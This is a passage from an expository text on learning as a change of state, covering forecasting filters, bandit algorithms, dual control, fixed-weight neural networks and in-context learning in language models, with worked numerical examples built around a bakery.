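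Suppose $E$ is 0, $M$ is 10, and each new error makes up a fifth of each updated average. Sales then exceed the forecast by 20, so $E$ becomes 4, $M$ becomes 12, and the weight is one third. If the next error is also +20, $E$ rises to 7.2, $M$ rises to 13.6, and the weight rises to 0.53. If it is −20, $E$ falls to −0.8, $M$ still rises to 13.6, and the weight drops to 0.06. Two bakeries that started with the same program could therefore give very different weights to the same day's sales.

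Adaptive Kalman filters work on a similar principle. The standard filter's assumptions imply that the squared errors $(y - s)^2$ should average $P + r$. An adaptive filter compares this value with the average of its actual squared errors and revises $q$ or $r$ when they differ. A larger $r$ lowers the gain, while a larger $q$ raises it. The order of the errors helps to determine which to revise, since a run of errors in one direction suggests that the level is moving faster than the current $q$ implies.

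Nobody can calculate the gains of these programs in advance, because they depend on future sales. The state-space argument still applies to them. For the Trigg and Leach method, the enlarged state is $(s, E, M)$, and the rule that updates it never changes. The standard filter and the adaptive one are both fixed rules, but only the standard filter's gain can be predicted from the rule and the starting state alone.

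Controllers that estimate the properties of a machine while running it have a gain that depends on the data for another reason. Bernhardsson and Åström give an example that uses recursive least squares, a method that updates the best-fitting parameters after each measurement. The controller estimates how strongly a machine's output depends on its previous output. The uncertainty $P$ of that estimate changes by

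$P' = P - \dfrac{P^2 y^2}{1 + y^2 P}$

where $y$ is the previous output. Starting from $P = 1$, an output of 1 cuts the uncertainty to 0.5, and an output of 3 cuts it to 0.1. Large swings are informative. The controller's purpose, however, is to keep the output close to zero, so the better it does its job, the less it finds out about the machine. The bakery's filter has no such conflict, because its estimates have no effect on how much bread people want.

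### Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

The bandit problem is entirely about the conflict between performing well and finding out more. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe a room with several gambling machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The player has a limited number of pulls and wants to win as often as possible. Choosing which of several headlines to show each visitor to a website is the same problem, with a click as the reward.

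A rule that always picks the machine with the best average so far can get stuck on the worse machine. Suppose machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 30 per cent, and the player tries each once. In 6 per cent of runs, A loses and B wins. A's average is then zero, while B's one win keeps its average above zero however often it loses afterwards, so the rule never returns to A.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 that avoids the trap. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". After $n$ plays in all, a machine that has been played $n_j$ times and has averaged $\bar{x}_j$ gets the index

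$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\dfrac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$

and the rule plays the machine with the highest index. The second term is an allowance for how little the player knows about the machine. It shrinks as the machine's own plays accumulate and grows slowly with the total.

The state is the number of plays and wins for each machine. The update rule adds one to the play count of the chosen machine, and one to its win count if it paid out. The output rule computes each machine's index and picks the machine with the highest. Cesa-Bianchi's slides, *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, list an opening phase in which the player tries every machine once. This phase needs no separate rule if we treat the index of an untried machine as infinite.

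Suppose that after ten plays A has won 3 times out of 6 and B has won 2 out of 4. Both averages are one half, but B has been played fewer times, so the rule picks B, and B loses.

| Total plays | A's record | B's record | A's index | B's index | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1.38 | 1.57 | B |
| 11 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.38 | A |

If B had won, its index would have been 1.58 and the rule would have picked B again. A's index rises slightly between the two rows, although nobody played A, because the total number of plays went up. This rise prevents the trap. In the unlucky start described above, UCB1 goes back to A on the fifth play if B loses twice in a row. Even if B won every time, UCB1 would go back to A on the seventh play.

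Auer and colleagues call UCB1 a deterministic policy, and they define a policy as an algorithm that chooses the next machine from the sequence of past plays and rewards. In the terms used here, that is a history-based policy, and it stays the same throughout. They also proved a limit on its expected loss compared with always playing the best machine. Guarantees of this kind affect what a designer can foresee.

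Their experiments show how much performance can depend on a parameter that learning does not change. One of the algorithms compared with UCB1 plays a random machine with a probability that falls in proportion to $1/n$, and otherwise plays the machine with the best average. The designer sets the amount of random play through a constant $c$. On seven test problems, each with 100,000 plays and averaged over 100 runs, this algorithm was almost always the best when $c$ was well tuned to the problem. No single value of $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance degraded quickly when $c$ was poorly chosen. The win counts were part of the state and adapted to each problem, while $c$ was a fixed parameter of the rule.

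### Thompson sampling

The statistician William Thompson had proposed a different solution in 1933, now called Thompson sampling. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) describes it as acting optimally under one sample from the current probabilistic model of the environment. The program draws one possible description of the environment at random, weighted by current probabilities, acts as if it were true, and draws again the next time.

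For machines that pay 1 or 0, the usual model is a Beta distribution over each machine's possible payoff rates, which has two parameters. An untried machine starts at Beta(1, 1), under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The update rule adds one to the first parameter after a win and one to the second after a loss. The output rule draws a payoff rate from each machine's distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. The state consists of the two parameters for every machine and the seed for the random draws.

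With A at 3 wins in 6 and B at 2 in 4, the distributions are Beta(4, 4) and Beta(3, 3). Both are symmetric around one half, so the program plays each machine with probability one half. If it plays B and loses, B's distribution becomes Beta(3, 4), and the probability of playing B next falls to about 0.38. If it plays B and wins, that probability rises to about 0.62.

The random draw makes the program explore. Suppose A has a long record and its distribution has a mean of 0.7, while B is untried. B's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds A's three times in ten. As B's record grows, its distribution narrows, and if B really is worse, its draws exceed A's less and less often.

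### The Gittins index

Apart from the seed, UCB1 and Thompson sampling store the same information and update it in the same way. They differ only in the output rule. In the 1970s, John Gittins found the best output rule for one version of the bandit problem.

A short calculation shows what makes the problem hard. Suppose one machine is known to pay 55 per cent of the time, and another is untried, with all payoff rates equally likely. Kaelbling and colleagues give the expected rate after $w$ wins in $n$ plays as $(w+1)/(n+2)$, which is one half for the untried machine. With one pull left, the known machine is better. With two pulls left, playing the known machine twice yields 1.1 wins on average. Trying the other machine first yields 0.5 on the first pull. If it wins, its expected rate rises to two thirds and the player stays with it. If it loses, the player goes back to the known machine.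 The total is

$0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.55 \approx 1.108$

so the untried machine is now the better first choice, though nothing about either machine has changed. The advantage comes from what the player may find out in time to use it.

We can express the value of the untried machine as the payoff rate of a known machine that would be equally attractive. This break-even rate is 0.5 with one pull left, 5/9 (about 0.56) with two, and about 0.59 with three.

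The Gittins index applies the same idea to an endless series of plays in which later rewards count for less. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarise it as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Their simplest example uses boxes instead of slot machines. A player may open any number of boxes, at a cost of 1 each, and then keeps the contents of just one. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one half, box 2 contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. A third box is already open and contains 10.

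A player who looks only one step ahead opens box 1, because it improves on the 10 by 1 on average and box 2 by only 0.6. But opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, yields 11.4 on average, while the reverse order yields 11.3. The index gives the better order. A box's index $g$ is the amount the player would need to have in hand for opening the box to bring no gain on average. Solving $\tfrac{1}{2}(14 - g) = 1$ gives 12 for box 1, and solving $\tfrac{1}{5}(18 - g) = 1$ gives 13 for box 2. The player opens the closed box with the highest index and stops when no closed box has an index above the best amount found.

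For the slot machines, Scully and Terenin treat the two Beta numbers $(a, b)$ as the state of a process with a known law. When the player plays a machine in state $(a, b)$, the state becomes $(a+1, b)$ with probability $a/(a+b)$, and $(a, b+1)$ otherwise. The law does not include the machine's true payoff rate, which is unknown. It describes how the player's belief will change, using probabilities computed from that belief, and it is fully specified before the first play. The index is then a fixed function of $(a, b)$. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that tables of the index have been published for certain discount factors. The player looks up each machine's record and plays the machine with the highest entry.

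Such a player learns, in the sense that experience changes what it does, but it only counts and looks up numbers in a printed table. Scully and Terenin present a theorem that a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an option with the highest index.

The index also makes the lookup table much smaller. With ten machines and up to 100 plays, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible combined records, so a table that assigned an action to each would be too large to store. A table of indices needs only 5,151 entries, one for each record that a single machine can have in 100 plays, and the same table serves all ten machines.

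This simplification requires the machines to be independent of one another and each machine's state to stay fixed while the player uses another. Scully and Terenin call the optimality result "rather fragile", although the index often performs well even where it is no longer optimal. The index is also difficult to compute exactly in the Beta case because the counts can grow without limit, so practical methods approximate it.

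### Dual control and the belief as a state

Replacing an unknown payoff rate with a belief that changes by a known law works far beyond slot machines. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum applied this approach to machines whose properties the controller does not know. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) credits his theory, dual control, as the first framework for optimal control that includes beliefs in the state.

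The designer starts by writing down a probability distribution over everything unknown. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the current distribution into the next one. The distribution and whatever the controller can observe of the machine together form the state for choosing actions, called the hyperstate. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the version that AI researchers use, the Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the optimal learning policy maps hyperstates to actions.

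In *Adaptive Control – A Way to Deal with Uncertainty* (1987), Karl Johan Åström divides the resulting controller into an estimator, which computes the hyperstate, and a fixed function, which turns the hyperstate into a control action. The function can be worked out in advance, so only the hyperstate has to be updated while the controller runs. This design applies the state-space argument to engineering. Unlike the usual adaptive controller, it does not distinguish slowly changing parameters from other quantities that change fast, and Åström points out that it can therefore cope with very rapid changes in the parameters.

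His main example is a process with an output $y$ that the controller wants to keep at zero:

$y' = y + bu + e$

Here $u$ is the control action, $e$ is noise, and $b$ is the effect of the control action, which is unknown to the controller. Even the sign of $b$ may be unknown. The hyperstate consists of the output $y$, the estimate $\hat{b}$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$.

One way to act is to treat the estimate as if it were exact, which gives $u = -y/\hat{b}$. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Another is to minimise the expected squared output one step ahead, which gives the cautious law

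$u = -\dfrac{\hat{b}\,y}{\hat{b}^2 + \sigma^2}$

Suppose $y = 2$, $\hat{b} = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and the noise variance is 1. The variance of the estimate after the action is $\sigma^2/(1 + u^2\sigma^2)$, by a formula that Klenske and Hennig give for the same kind of process.

| Control law | Action $u$ | Variance of the estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −4 | 0.06 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | 0.61 |
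| No action | 0 | 1 |

The bold action reveals far more about $b$ than the cautious one, but it is also dangerous. If $b$ is really 2, the bold action moves the output from 2 to −6, while the cautious action brings it to 0.4. The uncertainty in the last column depends on the action, whereas the variance of the bakery's filter followed a schedule fixed in advance. Feldbaum called this double influence the dual effect, which *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) explains as the interplay between a control's effect on the state and its influence on what the controller can estimate.

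Caution can prevent almost all learning. With $\sigma = 10$ in the same example, the cautious action shrinks to about −0.01, and the variance falls only from 100 to 99. High uncertainty keeps the action small, and such a small action yields too little information to reduce the uncertainty much. Klenske and Hennig report that engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

Certainty equivalence does not solve the problem either. It learns a lot when the output is far from zero, but only as a by-product. When $y$ is zero, both formulas give zero control, however uncertain the estimate is. Acting to gain information is worthwhile only if the controller looks at least two steps ahead, so that it can use what it learns. Klenske and Hennig computed the two-step case by sampling and found that the expected cost was lowest on either side of zero control, not at zero. The best action in that case disturbs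 the machine a little to learn how it responds, which engineers call probing.

Åström simulated a dual controller on a process whose gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign halfway through. The controller handled this with little difficulty. It was already probing well before the sign changed, and it switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. A fixed function of three numbers produced all of this behaviour, which an observer might describe as curiosity followed by hesitation.

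The fixed map from beliefs to actions exists as a mathematical object, like the optimal move in every chess position, but in most applications nobody can compute it. Åström notes that the equation for it can be solved numerically only in very simple cases, and Klenske and Hennig say that no exact solution is practical for most systems. Engineers therefore use approximations, such as a certainty-equivalent controller with a small test signal added.

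The construction also depends on the model the designer supplied at the start. Sinha and Mahajan point out that updating a belief state requires a model of how the system works, so a learner without one can't use the method. Even with a model, the belief can move only among the possibilities the model contains. The Beta counts, for example, assume that a machine's payoff rate never changes. If a machine with 500 wins in 1,000 plays stops paying, its expected rate is still about 0.45 after another 100 losses. An exponentially smoothed estimate would have fallen noticeably within days, because the model behind it allows for drift.

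### Passive and active learners

The forecasts of the smoother and the standard Kalman filter don't influence the next observation, so we can run both on an old sales record and get exactly the forecasts they would have made at the time. We can also run ten versions with different weights on the same record and compare them fairly.

This does not work for a bandit algorithm. The player sees only the payoff of the machine it chose, so a record made by one algorithm lacks the payoffs that another would have seen. For example, if the player always chose A, the record contains nothing about B. Kaelbling and colleagues describe this as a main difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, in which a program receives examples with the right answers attached. A reinforcement learner is not told which action would have been best, and it has to gather useful experience itself.

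Because of this loop, early luck can have lasting effects. Two copies of the rule that always picks the option with the best average can separate after a single play. One then receives only A's payoffs and the other only B's, so neither gets data that would correct it. By contrast, two smoothers with different first forecasts grow more alike with each day of shared sales data. If the payoffs depend on other learners, as when two sellers let bandit algorithms set their prices, each algorithm's choices also change the data the other receives.

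A controller can influence the data it receives without making that data informative. Bernhardsson and Åström describe a machine that follows $y' = ay + bu$ plus noise, under a controller that always applies $u = -ky$. The output then follows $y' = (a - bk)y$ plus noise, so the data depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a - bk$. With $k = 1$, a machine with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$ behaves exactly like one with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 1$, and the two remain indistinguishable however much data this controller produces. The controller has to depart from its rule now and then, which is why they say that control should be "directing as well as investigating".

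Whether a learner is passive also depends on where it is installed. The bakery's forecasts had no effect on its sales because it always baked more than enough. Suppose it now bakes exactly as many loaves as it forecasts, throws away what is left each evening and records what it sold. On the first day it bakes 90 and customers want 120, but it records sales of 90, so the forecast stays at 90. The same happens on the next two days, when customers want 100 and 130. The formula that gave 100, 100 and 110 now gives 90 every day, and will keep doing so as long as demand stays above 90. Like the gambler who never goes back to machine A, the smoother no longer gets the data that would correct its estimate.

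The remedy is also the same. If the bakery bakes 30 loaves more than the forecast, it meets demand on all three days, records 120, 100 and 130, and arrives at a forecast of 110. To get this information, it has to accept 30 unsold loaves on the second day.

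## Neural networks that train, and networks that learn with frozen weights

The state-space argument applies to neural networks as well as to bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm for ten machines stores twenty numbers, each with a clear meaning, while a neural network may store billions, few of which mean anything on their own. But training a network still means applying one update rule repeatedly, and the simplest network trains by the same formula that the bakery used to forecast its sales.

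### Training as a change of state

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. To train the network, a program presents an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

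$w' = w - \eta\, \dfrac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial w}$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In networks with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation computes the derivatives by working backwards from the output.

Consider a network with one weight, whose output for the input $x$ is $wx$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - wx)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer, the derivative is $-(y - wx)x$ and the update becomes

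$w' = w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x$

When the input is always 1, this reduces to $w' = w + \eta(y - w)$, which is exponential smoothing with the learning rate as the smoothing weight. With a learning rate of one third and a starting weight of 90, the network reproduces the bakery's forecasts exactly.

Most training programs also keep a running record of past gradients, called momentum. If $g$ is the current gradient, then

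$m' = \beta m - \eta g, \qquad w' = w + m'$

The record $m$ is part of the state. Suppose the weight is 100 and sales are exactly 100, so the gradient is zero. Plain gradient descent does not change the weight. But if $m$ is 10 after several days of rising sales, and $\beta$ is 0.9, the weight moves to 109 even though the forecast was perfect. Two networks with the same weights and the same next example can therefore change differently.

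Momentum is a form of exponential smoothing, applied to gradients instead of sales, and old values lose their influence just as quickly. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) points out that with the common setting of 0.9, everything more than 43 steps back contributes less than 1 per cent. The popular optimiser Adam also keeps a running average of the squared gradients, which is part of the state too.

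The remaining part of the state is the position in the data. A training program usually works through a stored list of examples in a shuffled order. If we count the list and the shuffling seed as part of the system, the run takes no outside input, and its starting state determines the final weights, apart from rounding differences on chips that add numbers in a varying order. Engineers who interrupt a run save the optimiser's averages and the position along with the weights, because restarting from the weights alone would change the rest of the run.

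When training is over, the developer usually freezes the weights. It seems natural to conclude that the network can no longer learn.

### Moving the learning from the weights to the signals

In 1991 N. E. Cotter and P. R. Conwell proved a theorem that contradicts this conclusion. As Younger and Redd (2010) state it in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, for any neural network and the learning algorithm that changes its weights, there is an equivalent network with fixed weights that can learn the same mappings.

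The proof relies on universal approximation, the result that a network with enough units can come as close as we like to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. A learning algorithm is also a function. It takes a network's current weights, an input and the right answer, and returns the new weights. A second network with suitable fixed weights can therefore approximate it. If we feed the second network's output back into its input, the first network's weights circulate as signals, and the second network's fixed weights implement the learning algorithm.

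A fixed-weight network without a loop always gives the same output for the same input, so Younger and Redd note that the network must be recurrent (its signals feed back into it) even if the original was not. Its inputs must also include the right answers, or some other corrective feedback, because no outside program corrects it any more.

Cotter and Conwell's theorem proves that such a network exists but doesn't show how to build one. Younger and Redd had a practical reason to build one. They were working on optical computers, in which light passes through a medium whose darkness at each point serves as a weight. The light takes nanoseconds, but changing the medium takes milliseconds, so ordinary training is slow. If the learning happens in the light signals, the medium can be as cheap and unchangeable as 35 mm film.

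They broke the learning algorithm into small tasks, trained or designed a small network for each, and joined the networks by hand with the right delays. Even the rule for one weight is awkward to build this way, because it contains the product $wx$. Once $w$ is a signal, $wx$ is a product of two signals. An ordinary unit multiplies signals only by fixed weights, so the multiplication needs its own network.

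| Network | Task | Neurons | Connections | Steps to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uMULT | multiply two signals (no learning) | 13 | 30 | – |
| PlanTran | learn to imitate a neuron with one weight | 29 | 100 | 13 |
| BooLean | learn any of 14 two-input logic functions | 33 | 56 | 15 to 75 |

To test PlanTran, Younger and Redd picked a hidden weight between −4 and 4 at random and fed the network pairs of inputs and right answers. It converged in about 13 steps on average, and they describe the learning rates as very comparable to those of ordinary step-by-step backpropagation. PlanTran needed 100 fixed connections in place of one adjustable weight. This comparison is slightly unfair to PlanTran because it doesn't count whatever runs an ordinary network's training program.

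The number of connections needed depends heavily on the hardware. BooLean does about three times the work of PlanTran with roughly half the connections, because its signals are random trains of pulses. If one train is on half the time and an independent one is on 40 per cent of the time, both are on 20 per cent of the time, so an AND gate multiplies the two fractions. A version of BooLean for ordinary signals needed more than 300 connections.

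Small approximation errors can also build up when a network's output feeds back into it. Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007) had to deal with this problem in their own existence proof, in *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks*. Their network receives a noisy signal that comes from one of several known formulas with an unknown parameter, and it must identify both the formula and the parameter within a limited time.

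Tyukin and colleagues first designed an ideal system that simulates each formula with a trial value of the parameter. While the simulation and the real signal differ, the trial value sweeps back and forth across its range, slowing as the difference shrinks and stopping when the two match. Tiny changes to this system's equations might completely alter its long-run behaviour, so a network that approximated them might not reproduce that behaviour. They therefore added a small constant speed so that the sweep never stops. The modified system repeatedly returns close to the right value and can stay there for as long as the designer wants, and a network with fixed weights can approximate it.

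The proof also requires the noise to be small and the signal to keep revealing the parameter. In one of the paper's examples, the informative part of the signal switches off for longer and longer periods, so no network could recover the parameter within a fixed time.

### Networks that acquire a learning algorithm through training

Younger and Redd built a known learning algorithm into their networks, but training can also produce a learning algorithm. In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues (*RL²*) and Jane Wang and colleagues (*Learning to Reinforcement Learn*) trained recurrent networks on many related tasks, such as sets of slot machines with new payoff rates each time. The networks received their own last action and reward as inputs, and their signals carried over from one play to the next. Ordinary training adjusted the weights slowly over many tasks. After the weights were frozen, the networks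 still shifted towards the better machine when given a new set. The circulating signals kept a record of past results, as the counts of plays and wins do in UCB1.

Large language models acquired a similar ability from training to predict the next piece of text. If a prompt lists ten made-up words, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule, and ends with an eleventh, a model may label the new word correctly although its weights are frozen. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers can draw on all the earlier text at every step. The text so far therefore acts as the state, and the update rule appends to it.

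Researchers disagree about whether the model learns the task from the prompt or merely recognises it. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed models whose training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a model can efficiently pick up one of these tasks from examples in its input, and concluded that this is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Such a model resembles a dual controller, which can only shift probability among the possibilities built into its design.

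Experiments by Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) suggest that models do more than recognize tasks from training. The models' predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt, and the models could learn novel tasks, although they struggled to fully overcome preferences acquired in training. These results are compatible with Wies and colleagues' proof, because it covers only tasks that are already in the training mixture. Whether a model recognizes a task or learns a new one, the examples change its state but not its weights.

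### Context as an implicit change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that we can also describe a prompt's effect as a change of weights. In a transformer, an attention layer combines the current piece of text, the query $x$, with the context $C$ and passes the result to an ordinary feed-forward network. Let $A(C, x)$ be the attention layer's output with the context, $A(x)$ its output without the context, and $W$ the weights of the next layer.

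Suppose the weight $W$ and the attention output are single numbers. $W$ is 4, and the attention output for some query is 2 without the context and 3 with it. With the context, the next layer computes $4 \times 3 = 12$. Without the context, it would compute the same result if its weight were 6, since $6 \times 2 = 12$. The context therefore has the same effect on this query as adding 2 to the weight.

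In a real layer the outputs are lists of numbers and the weights form a matrix, so many changes would do. Dherin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one smallest change, provided that $A(x)$ is not zero:

$\Delta W = \dfrac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$

This matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. The result also holds for stacks of layers. In a test on a ten-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems, the outputs with the context matched those with altered weights to about one part in a million.

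They call the change implicit because the computer never makes it. The computer uses the original weights and the context, and the theorem shows only that changed weights without the context would give the same output. The change also depends on the query. If the attention output for another query is 1 without the context and 3 with it, the weight has to rise from 4 to 12, not to 6. The theorem therefore does not give a single set of weights that could replace the prompt for all queries.

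The theorem also doesn't prove that the model learns anything, since it holds for any prompt, including a meaningless one, and for a network with random, untrained weights. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the successive changes, one for each piece of context, as steps of gradient descent. But they acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of additions can be written that way with a suitable loss.

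Better evidence of learning comes from cases where the loss measures success at a task. Dherin and colleagues show that, for a simplified attention layer with suitably chosen weights, reading a set of examples has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the squared error. They also compared the implicit changes in a trained transformer with explicit training on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new queries similarly, and the two changes pointed in closely similar directions.

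These were regression problems, and the result may not carry over to language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) found that examples in the prompt change a language model's output probabilities differently than gradient descent does. They call the equivalence of the two "an open hypothesis".

### The delta rule as training and as memory

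Some sequence layers do compute a gradient step while processing text. These layers have two sets of numbers that work as weights. The slow weights, which change only during training, turn each piece of text into a key $k$ and a value $v$, which are lists of numbers. The fast weights form a matrix $S$ that resets for each text and changes at every step. The layer retrieves information by multiplying $S$ by a query.

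The simplest such layer, linear attention, adds each new association to the matrix:

$S' = S + v k^{\mathsf T}$

Here $v k^{\mathsf T}$ is a table of every product of an entry of $v$ and an entry of $k$. Suppose the bakery stores its sales this way, with the key $(1, 0)$ for weekdays and $(0, 1)$ for Saturdays. After two Saturdays with sales of 180 loaves each, the memory returns 360 for a Saturday, because the rule adds each new value regardless of what is already stored.

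The delta rule stores only the part that the memory got wrong:

$S' = S + b\,(v - Sk)\,k^{\mathsf T}$

The product $Sk$ is the value the memory currently returns for the key, and $b$ sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose $S$ is $(100, 150)$, $b$ is one third, and Saturday's sales are 180. The memory returns 150, the error is 30, and $S$ becomes $(100, 160)$. When the key is the single number 1, the equation becomes $S' = S + b(v - S)$, which is exponential smoothing again. With two separate keys, the layer runs two smoothers.

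The delta rule is also the gradient step for the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v - Sk \rVert^2$. If we replace each matrix and list with a single number, it becomes the formula for training the one-weight network, with $S$ for $w$, $k$ for $x$ and $b$ for $\eta$. An engineer will say that the equation trains the network or that the network is reading its input with frozen weights, depending on whether they call $S$ a weight or a state.

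A Kalman-type layer calculates how much to correct, just as the Kalman filter does for the bakery. It stores a second matrix $P$, which represents its uncertainty, and replaces $b k^{\mathsf T}$ with a gain:

$S' = S + (v - Sk)\,g^{\mathsf T}, \qquad g = \dfrac{Pk}{k^{\mathsf T} P k + r}, \qquad P' = P - g\,k^{\mathsf T} P + Q$

Here $r$ and $Q$ correspond to the noise and drift variances in the bakery's filter, and for $k = 1$ the gain is the same $P/(P + r)$. In general, the gain depends on the keys the layer has received, but not on the values. After many weekdays and no Saturdays, such a layer gives the first Saturday's sales a large weight, whatever the weekday sales were. This improvement requires the layer to store and update $P$ as well as $S$.

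Behrouz and colleagues build a general theory on the similarity between training and reading. They describe a network and its optimiser as a set of nested learning processes, and rank the parts by how often each updates. While a linear-attention model trains, its fast matrix changes with every piece of text, and its slow weights change after a whole sequence. They also count pre-training as in-context learning, with the entire training data as the context.

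One example compares two versions of a transformer block that have almost the same formula. In the first, the final multiplication uses an ordinary weight matrix. In the second, it uses a fast matrix that starts from a trained value and then changes as the model processes its input. The versions differ in when the matrix changes, so whether a number is a weight or part of a memory depends on the time scale, as with the thermostat's set-point.

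On this view, the usual transformer combines two extremes. Its attention layers respond to every new piece of text, and its feed-forward weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues propose adding blocks that update at rates in between, so that fast blocks adapt quickly and forget soon, while slow ones keep information longer. They built a model called Hope this way and describe its results as promising, including in continual learning and on long texts.

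### Weights that change without learning

A network's weights can also change without the network learning anything, as a very small network shows. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, first published in 1992, Baxter (2025) used simulated evolution to find networks that could learn all four logic functions of one input. He bred populations of 8,192 networks and favoured those that made the fewest errors after being taught.

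One successful network had five units and two learnable weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Its other weights were fixed. To teach it a function, Baxter held the input and output units at the right values for each example in turn, and then released the output. Baxter treats the units and the learnable weights as one state of seven binary digits, with 128 possible values. The table gives the states the network settles into after learning either of the two constant functions.

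| Function learned | Input | Three hidden units | Two learnable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | +1 | +, +, + | +, + |
| Always +1 | −1 | +, +, + | −, + |
| Always −1 | +1 | −, −, − | −, + |
| Always −1 | −1 | −, −, − | +, + |

For two of the functions, changing the input flips one of the learnable weights, although the network goes on computing the function it has learned. Both functions occur with the same two pairs of weight values, so the weights alone do not distinguish them, but the hidden units do. For the other two functions, the weights stay the same while the hidden units change with the input. To identify what the network has learned, one has to look at its whole state.

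With a constant learning rate, the one-weight network changes its weight whenever sales differ from the forecast, even if the underlying demand never changes and every difference is due to chance. Weight changes can also destroy earlier learning. Behrouz and colleagues describe an optimiser that trains a network on one task after another. Its momentum comes to reflect only the current task, so it has no record of the directions that mattered for earlier tasks, and its steps may damage the network's performance on those tasks.

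Behrouz and colleagues define memory as a change that an input causes, and learning as the process of acquiring effective and useful memory. By this definition, a system learns when an input changes it in a way that improves its later behaviour, wherever the change is stored. Knowing which numbers changed is therefore not enough to tell whether the system learned.

### Persistence

Where a system stores what it has learned still matters in practice, most obviously for how long the learning lasts. A change to a language model's weights affects every later session. But when a session ends and the program discards the text, the model loses whatever it learned from that text, and the next session starts from the same state as the last one did. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

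That persistence can be a drawback when the facts change. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives examples of a language model's answers before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. One prompt contains the statement that an invented person, Cxx1h, lives in the city of Kjheergg, and a question about where Cxx1h lives. The original model answers Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned model answers Kxxh. The fine-tuned model does something similar for a second person but follows the prompt for three others. What a network learned through its weights can override information in its prompt, though it does not always do so.

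How long learning lasts depends on engineering choices and doesn't follow logically from where the learning is stored. A developer can save the text of a session and insert it into the next one, so that the learning lasts even though no weight has changed. A developer can also discard newly trained weights. PlanTran could keep its fixed weights on film for decades and still lose the value it had learned as soon as someone switched off the light.

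It may also be possible to move learning from the context into the weights. The exact weight change in Dherin and colleagues' theorem differs from query to query, so they looked for a single change that would work approximately for all queries. They computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries with the same context and fitted one fixed change to them. As the number of queries grew, the altered network without the context came close to matching the original network with the context, even on queries not used in the fitting. The test used a one-layer transformer on regression problems, so how well the method would work for a long conversation with a language model is unknown.

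### Capacity and generalisation

How much a system can learn with frozen weights depends on the size of its changing state. A transformer's state grows with the text until it reaches the limit of the context window. The matrix in a delta-rule layer has a fixed size, and associations interfere with one another when their keys overlap. Suppose the bakery's memory is $(100, 160)$ and a public holiday has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, because it is partly like a weekday and partly like a Saturday. The memory returns a forecast of 188 loaves. If sales are 218, the delta rule with $b = 1/3$ changes the memory to $(106, 168)$. This raises the weekday forecast by 6 loaves, although no weekday has passed. Because each key has two entries, the memory can hold only two independent associations, and any further one disturbs them.

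*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tests language models against a standard definition from learning theory. Under this definition, a system has learned a task if it probably makes few errors on new cases, even when these come from a different distribution than its examples. The definition does not require weights to change, so in-context learning can qualify, and experiments can test whether it does.

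De Wynter tested four models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks, with about 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks were puzzles such as deciding whether a string of symbols contains a given pattern or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples and as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models had to rely on the examples.

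More examples generally helped, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 of them, far more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. The wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to that of normal prompts with enough examples, so the models were evidently getting information from the examples.

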